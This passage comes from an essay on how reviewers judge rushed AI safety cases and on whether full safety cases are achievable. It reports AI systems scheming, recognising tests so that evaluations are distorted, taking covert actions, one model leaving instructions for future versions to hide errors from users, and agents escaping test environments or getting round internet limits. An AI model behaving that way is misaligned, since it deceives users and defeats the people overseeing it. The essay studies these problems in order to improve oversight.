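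In August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios. By September, Amodei had changed his mind about the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei doesn't want them to stop, because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that AI can be built safely.

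At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wants to protect its models better against theft and make their behaviour more reliable, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Sambad English reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of another while testing continued. Smaller research projects and some launches went ahead. On 9 November the company announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has therefore delayed work without having pledged to, but the lack of a pledge makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to account if it decides not to delay next time.

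Both companies now want rules that also bind their rivals. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let companies continue without penalising those that take more precautions. It also supports mandatory national requirements based on capability, and two Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. These assessments would come well before launch, when a delay is less disruptive.

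The reasoning is sound, even though each company stands to gain from slowing its competitors. A company that waits 60 days alone could lose much of a few months' lead. If the law makes every American developer wait 60 days, they stay in roughly the same order. Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind, would not have to wait unless their government agreed to a similar rule.

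## Judging a rushed case and deciding what to do with it

A decision-maker who receives a safety case a few days before a launch can't redo the work behind it, but a reviewer who starts in the right place can find out fairly quickly whether the producers finished that work.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six people examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means hiding aims that its developers did not intend. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Very early on, they found grounds for rejecting the case. They write that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have sent it back then and asked for the missing material before continuing. A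 reviewer should therefore start with the checks that take minutes and leave the slow tracing of evidence until later.

### Checks for haste

| Check | What a sound case shows | What a rushed case shows |
|---|---|---|
| Time and staff | Dates and person-weeks for each task, and a list of dropped tests | No record, or only a list of names |
| Version of the model | Important behavioural results from the version awaiting approval | Results from an earlier checkpoint, with no reason for relying on them |
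| Open hazards | An owner and an assessment for each | "Further work required", or new categories without new analysis |
| Text from the last case | Marked passages, with reasons why they still hold | Descriptions of the old model's tools, users or safeguards |
| Dissent | A named person's objections and the team's replies | Nothing, or a note dated after approval |
| Changes after review | Different claims, tests or safeguards | Different wording |
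| Evidence for each claim | Data or reasoning that a reviewer can inspect | A label such as "expert judgment" with little behind it |

A reviewer can ask for the record of time and staff in one email. If the plan allowed 22 weeks and the team had only 10, the reviewer should ask which tasks the team shortened. Some producers do good work but keep poor notes, so a missing record is only a reason to examine the rest of the case more closely.

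An engineer checks the version by comparing the identifier on each test result with that of the model awaiting approval. If an early checkpoint could help with a cyberattack, that is good evidence that the final model can too, but an early checkpoint's failure is much weaker evidence of safety, because later training may have added the ability. If the team repeats some tests on the final version and the results differ, it should stop relying on the other old results too. Even when the checkpoint is right, the tested system may differ from the one awaiting approval. The DeepMind reviewers couldn't tell whether the argument covered the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

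Counting open hazards is just as quick, and on the Nimrod it would have exposed the unfinished work. The reviewer should also check when each entry last changed, since a batch of hazards that all became "tolerable" in the final week needs an explanation. Producers can list their doubts honestly without resolving them. DeepMind's researchers named several defeaters themselves and said their case would still hold in the near future, but they didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why those risks were acceptable.

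A program that compares two documents will find copied text in seconds, but much of that text is harmless. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi skipped the introduction to the model's system card because Anthropic had not changed it. Anthropic also treated Opus 5 as having passed every threshold that it treated earlier models as passing. This is cautious because it carries over an assumption of danger, whereas carrying over an assumption of safety takes more justification. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report extended its conclusion to future models, but only within a stated scope, as METR noted. Any such scope needs an expiry condition. The DeepMind reviewers point out that some of the abilities that would undermine an inability argument, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer is trying to add them.

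If a safety case records no dissent, everyone may have agreed, or nobody may have had time to object. Decision-makers can produce some of the missing record themselves through short exercises, such as those that *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists for an imaginary company called RobotCorp. In one, a "pre-mortem", the project group imagines a bad outcome, traces it back to the decisions the group was most likely to have misjudged, and adds anything it learns to the safety case. In another, someone defends the decision in a single paragraph, and an independent peer who doesn't know the case judges that defense. People can do these exercises without thinking, so the reviewer should look for an objection that led to a change.

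Dates help to show whether a review had any effect. METR reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It received supporting material on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished on 27 April. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the revisions it expected from Anthropic resolved one significant issue and one minor one, but several other significant issues remained. Readers should also know whether a developer could veto publication of a review, as Anthropic could here, although METR did publish this one.

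### Tracing a claim to its evidence

The last check in the table takes the longest. The reviewer picks the claims the conclusion depends on most and traces each one back to its data.

One such claim in the DeepMind case was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. From this, DeepMind inferred that a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human expert. DeepMind gave its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. They also found counterexamples. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Both were accidents that required no stealth, so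 they are weak evidence of how often a hostile model would succeed, but they show that ordinary oversight can miss a very damaging change.

Evidence may also support a narrower claim than the one the producer makes. The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert stealth on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in actual use.

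Some problems are visible only in the raw data. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, but five had at first given other answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and one never directly answered the question. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who chose it might have meant a 1 per cent chance or a 49 per cent chance. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, although it had only summaries of the conversations. It objected that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result.

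METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. A bad argument in a safety case therefore doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but decision-makers shouldn't accept one just because they believe the model is safe.

These checks detect unfinished work, whatever its cause. Nobody has shown that DeepMind's case was rushed. The reviewers attributed its gaps to the state of the field, and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for a real decision or written it as research. The remedy depends on the cause, because another month helps a team that ran out of time but not one that has no valid test.

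### How two weak claims sink a case

Suppose a safety case has six claims, all of them necessary, and the reviewer is 97 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, multiplying as before gives:

0.97⁶ = 0.83

Now suppose haste leaves two of them at 80 per cent, perhaps because the team skipped validation of one test and ran another on an old checkpoint:

0.97⁴ × 0.80² = 0.57

The claims may not be independent, for example if the same tired engineer built three of the tests. The cautious method described earlier, which subtracts the total doubt from 100 per cent, still gives a guaranteed minimum for confidence in the case. Six doubts of 3 per cent leave 82 per cent, while four of 3 per cent and two of 20 per cent leave 48 per cent. Confidence falls to this minimum only if the doubts never overlap, meaning that no two claims would be wrong together. If the doubts overlap completely,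 the case is as strong as its weakest claim.

| Relation between the claims | All six at 97% | Two fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts never overlap (guaranteed minimum) | 82% | 48% |
| Independent | 83% | 57% |
| Doubts overlap completely | 97% | 80% |

The calculation is most useful for deciding where extra time should go. Making one of the strong claims certain raises the product only from 57 to 58 per cent, while restoring one weak claim to 97 per cent raises it to 69. Even perfect evidence for all four strong claims would raise it only to 64 per cent, so a producer who spends the last week polishing the best part of the case wastes most of that week.

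A confidence of 57 per cent in a safety case is confidence that the reasons it gives hold up. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues compare the number to a weather forecaster's record, meaning how often such forecasts prove right, as distinct from the forecast itself. The remaining 43 per cent is not the chance of disaster, because if one of the reasons fails, the system may still be safe for a reason nobody wrote down.

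The inputs are also judgments, since nobody can measure whether a claim deserves 97 per cent or 93. Six claims at 93 per cent multiply to 65 per cent, even when the case was not rushed. The DeepMind reviewers tried a related way of weighing evidence and found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". They reported categories from strong confirmation to disconfirmation instead of numbers. Assurance 2.0, the method behind these calculations, lets assessors adjust a result by hand, so a reviewer should ask for the reason behind every adjustment.

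A verbal rating can also stay the same when confidence in it falls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low" in August 2026, but held it with noticeably less conviction because its best tests had saturated. A decision-maker who compared only the ratings would have missed the change.

### Five possible decisions

Once the decision-maker knows which claims are weak, they have five main options: refuse approval, delay it, narrow the permitted use, approve for a limited period, or accept the risk openly.

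Refusing a case makes sense when the possible harm is grave and nobody can say what evidence would settle the matter. Refusal also keeps the burden of proof on the company, as a safety case is meant to do. But it prevents whatever good the model would have done, and may let a less careful competitor get ahead. A company can also get around a refusal by sending the same case to a more sympathetic approver.

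A delay makes sense when somebody knows how to repair the fault, such as when the team hasn't repeated a red-team attack since it fixed a safeguard. The delay should be long enough to finish the repair. If the retest takes three weeks, a one-week delay may look responsible, but it doesn't leave enough time. A delay bypasses the safety case when everyone treats the new date as the approval, or when the model is already in use and stays in use while the work continues.

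Narrowing the use can remove the need for a weak claim. Suppose both 80 per cent claims in the example concern agents with internet access. Without that access, the case needs only the four strong claims, plus a new one that the block works. If the reviewer is 97 per cent confident in the block, the five confidence levels multiply to 0.97⁵, or 86 per cent. Narrowing the use is often the best choice for a developer under pressure, since customers get something and the argument improves, but it fails if the limits are vague. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", and the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The approval should name the teams, tasks and tools, and any addition should need a new decision, or the use will widen a little at a time.

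Approving a model for a limited period lets the developer learn from experience. In its review of the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from real use was especially helpful because METR suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the alignment assessment.

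But a few quiet weeks are poor evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a major incident is the same every week, eight weeks without one can only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a weekly chance above about 31 per cent. This option therefore suits harms that are small, visible and reversible. The approval should state what evidence is missing, who will supply it, which events end the approval early, and when it lapses unless somebody renews it. Renewal should not be automatic, because that would turn the approval into a full one. New events can also make an old assessment too optimistic. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations came to light in 2026.

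Finally, the decision-maker can accept the risk openly. Some risk remains in every system, and waiting may also be dangerous, for example if the new model closes a security hole in the old one. The decision-maker should sign an estimate of the risk's size and say who would bear it. Acceptance is suspect without such an estimate, or when the company gains from the launch and the public bears the harm.

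Outsiders can't easily check whether a developer is being open, because it can withhold the awkward parts. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the Opus 4.6 report, judging their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were material. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI will have another remedy. According to thezvi, Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, and OpenAI won't be allowed to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. A decision-maker who approves an incomplete case could publish a similar list of unassessed questions.

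### Greenblatt's argument that full cases are unlikely

All five options assume that a complete safety case is possible. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argued in January 2025 that one probably won't be possible for very capable AI if that AI arrives soon.

He defined a "high-assurance" safety case as a structured, auditable argument that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. As a rough limit, he suggested a total chance below 0.25 per cent over the life of the company. He put a company's chance of making such a case at under 20 per cent if, within four years, it builds and uses an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work that can be done remotely.

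Part of the obstacle is security, because the developer's safeguards no longer protect anyone if a hostile state steals the model's weights. Greenblatt thought the developer would very likely need Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which means withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubted that any company could reach SL5 in four years without crippling its productivity. SL4 probably wouldn't be enough. Asher Brass, commenting on another plan for short timelines, wrote that a company at SL4 should expect such states to steal its weights if they made the theft a top priority.

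The other part is scheming. Greenblatt imagined a case in which the model's design, its behaviour, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all pointed away from scheming. He gave this case about a 15 per cent chance. Even then, he expected a 3 per cent probability that the model was scheming. To lower that to 0.25 per cent, he said, the developer would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1.

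A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the model were safe than if it were scheming. A 3 per cent probability of scheming is odds of about 1 to 32. Evidence with a ratio of 13 to 1 lowers those odds to about 1 to 420, or 0.24 per cent. Reaching exactly 0.25 per cent would take a ratio of 12.3, so Greenblatt's figure of 13 is right, with a little rounding up.

Such evidence is hard to get from behaviour alone. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99 per cent of the time. For a pass to count 13 to 1 in favour of safety, a scheming model would have to pass less than 8 per cent of the time. If the scheming model recognises the test and behaves well in half of all cases, a pass counts only about 2 to 1 in favour of safety. Repeating the test adds little if the model recognises it every time.

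The developer could instead argue that its controls would stop a scheming model from doing serious harm. Greenblatt considered this promising, but he thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that the company could not reduce risk tenfold without becoming uncompetitive.

The required ratio depends heavily on the starting probability of scheming and on the limit chosen. Greenblatt had some sympathy for a limit of 1 per cent, which would need a ratio of only about 3 from the same starting probability. Starting from 20 per cent, the limit of 0.25 per cent would need a ratio of about 100. As he made clear, his numbers are one well-informed person's guesses. A looser limit would leave the security problem in place.

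He also considered whether AI systems could speed up the safety work. On optimistic assumptions, he estimated that they could add about six years' worth of research before the expert-level system arrived. About five of those years would come from AI that already made research ten times faster, and the company would need to show that this AI wasn't sabotaging the work.

He also didn't expect companies to stop and wait. Pausing long enough to finish the safety case might take many years, and the company would lose its place at the frontier. He thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its lead to reduce the danger from others.

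### What 2025 and 2026 have changed

Nearly half of Greenblatt's four years have passed, and his prediction is still open. He was right that companies would not bind themselves to wait, at least in the case of Anthropic, which in February 2026 withdrew its pledge to pause. But he also wrote that few companies had publicly said it might ever be good to slow down for safety, which is no longer true. OpenAI's pauses show that a company will stop some work for days or weeks, but he had much longer pauses in mind, so they are little evidence of whether any company would wait for years.

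The evidence on scheming is mixed. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training, developed with Apollo Research, that taught two models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

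The thirtyfold reduction can't be compared directly with the 13 to 1 ratio because they measure different things. OpenAI counted how often the models misbehaved in tests, while Greenblatt needs to know how much those tests would reveal about a model that was trying to pass them. OpenAI also warned that rare but serious failures remained and that the models' growing ability to notice tests might have distorted the results.

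In 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports this, citing TechCrunch. It is encouraging that OpenAI detected the behaviour, but the favourable run of evidence Greenblatt imagined would not include it. His 15 per cent now looks generous for models trained this way, though a different method could change that.

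The evidence on security is less direct, because the breaches of 2026 involved agents getting out of test environments rather than foreign states stealing weights. But developers who leave gaps in those environments are probably far from being able to keep out the best-equipped intelligence services.

### Whether a partial case still helps

Greenblatt's argument concerns extreme risks from systems more capable than people. A developer that can't bring an existential risk below 0.25 per cent may still be able to make a sound case for, say, an internal coding assistant with no internet access. The dispute is about what to do when a developer can't make the full case.

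One reply is that even an incomplete case exposes gaps. Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, expects most of the value to come from researchers thinking more clearly. His example is a failure too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. If a model fails once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1 per cent chance of showing a failure, while ten million real ones will produce about ten. Somebody who has to justify the step from tests to use will run into this problem, which is easy to miss in a list of passed tests. When an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions in September, the safety case for the run had already stated the assumption that failed.

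Greenblatt objects that writing a safety case requires researchers to argue that a model is safe, which makes them worse at noticing when it isn't. He would prefer that they collect evidence about the risk, including evidence clear enough to persuade others of a danger. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting such evidence throughout development. They think he has rediscovered an old complaint about "paper safety", meaning documents that merely confirm what a company has already decided. Both sides could accept a document that gives the strongest evidence against approval as much space as the evidence for it.

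False assurance is the more serious worry because it can leave a company worse off than having no case. Executives may be careful with a safeguard they know nobody has checked, but they may be less careful if they have a 200-page argument that it works. The Nimrod's safety case had this effect. A case marked "incomplete", with its two weakest claims on the first page, is less likely to mislead decision-makers than a finished-looking one with the same faults.

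Others would spend the effort on something other than the safety case. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks safety researchers focus far too much on situations in which companies will accept expensive and inconvenient measures. If a company is going to launch anyway, inexpensive, easy safeguards may prevent more harm than a longer argument. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in six person-weeks. In the worked example above, that much time would cover only the written argument and confidence assessment.

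That comparison supports changing priorities more than giving up on safety cases. In the same example, building evaluations, running them and testing safeguards took 62 of the 98 person-weeks, and a developer who cared only about safeguards would still need much of that work. Choosing which safeguards to build also requires a list of hazards. A team with only a few weeks could reasonably list the hazards, test and repair the most important safeguards, and write a short account of what it doesn't know. It should drop tests whose results wouldn't change what anyone does.

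Outside pressure might also change how much time companies allow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes OpenAI's new outside assessments partly to political pressure. California sued the company the same week. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

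So far this pressure has brought in assessors but hasn't guaranteed anyone a minimum number of weeks before a launch. Greenblatt thought strong government action was unlikely to come fast enough, but he acknowledged that clear evidence of danger could change that. A public record of which claims a developer couldn't support, and how long it had spent trying, would give a regulator or a court something specific to act on.
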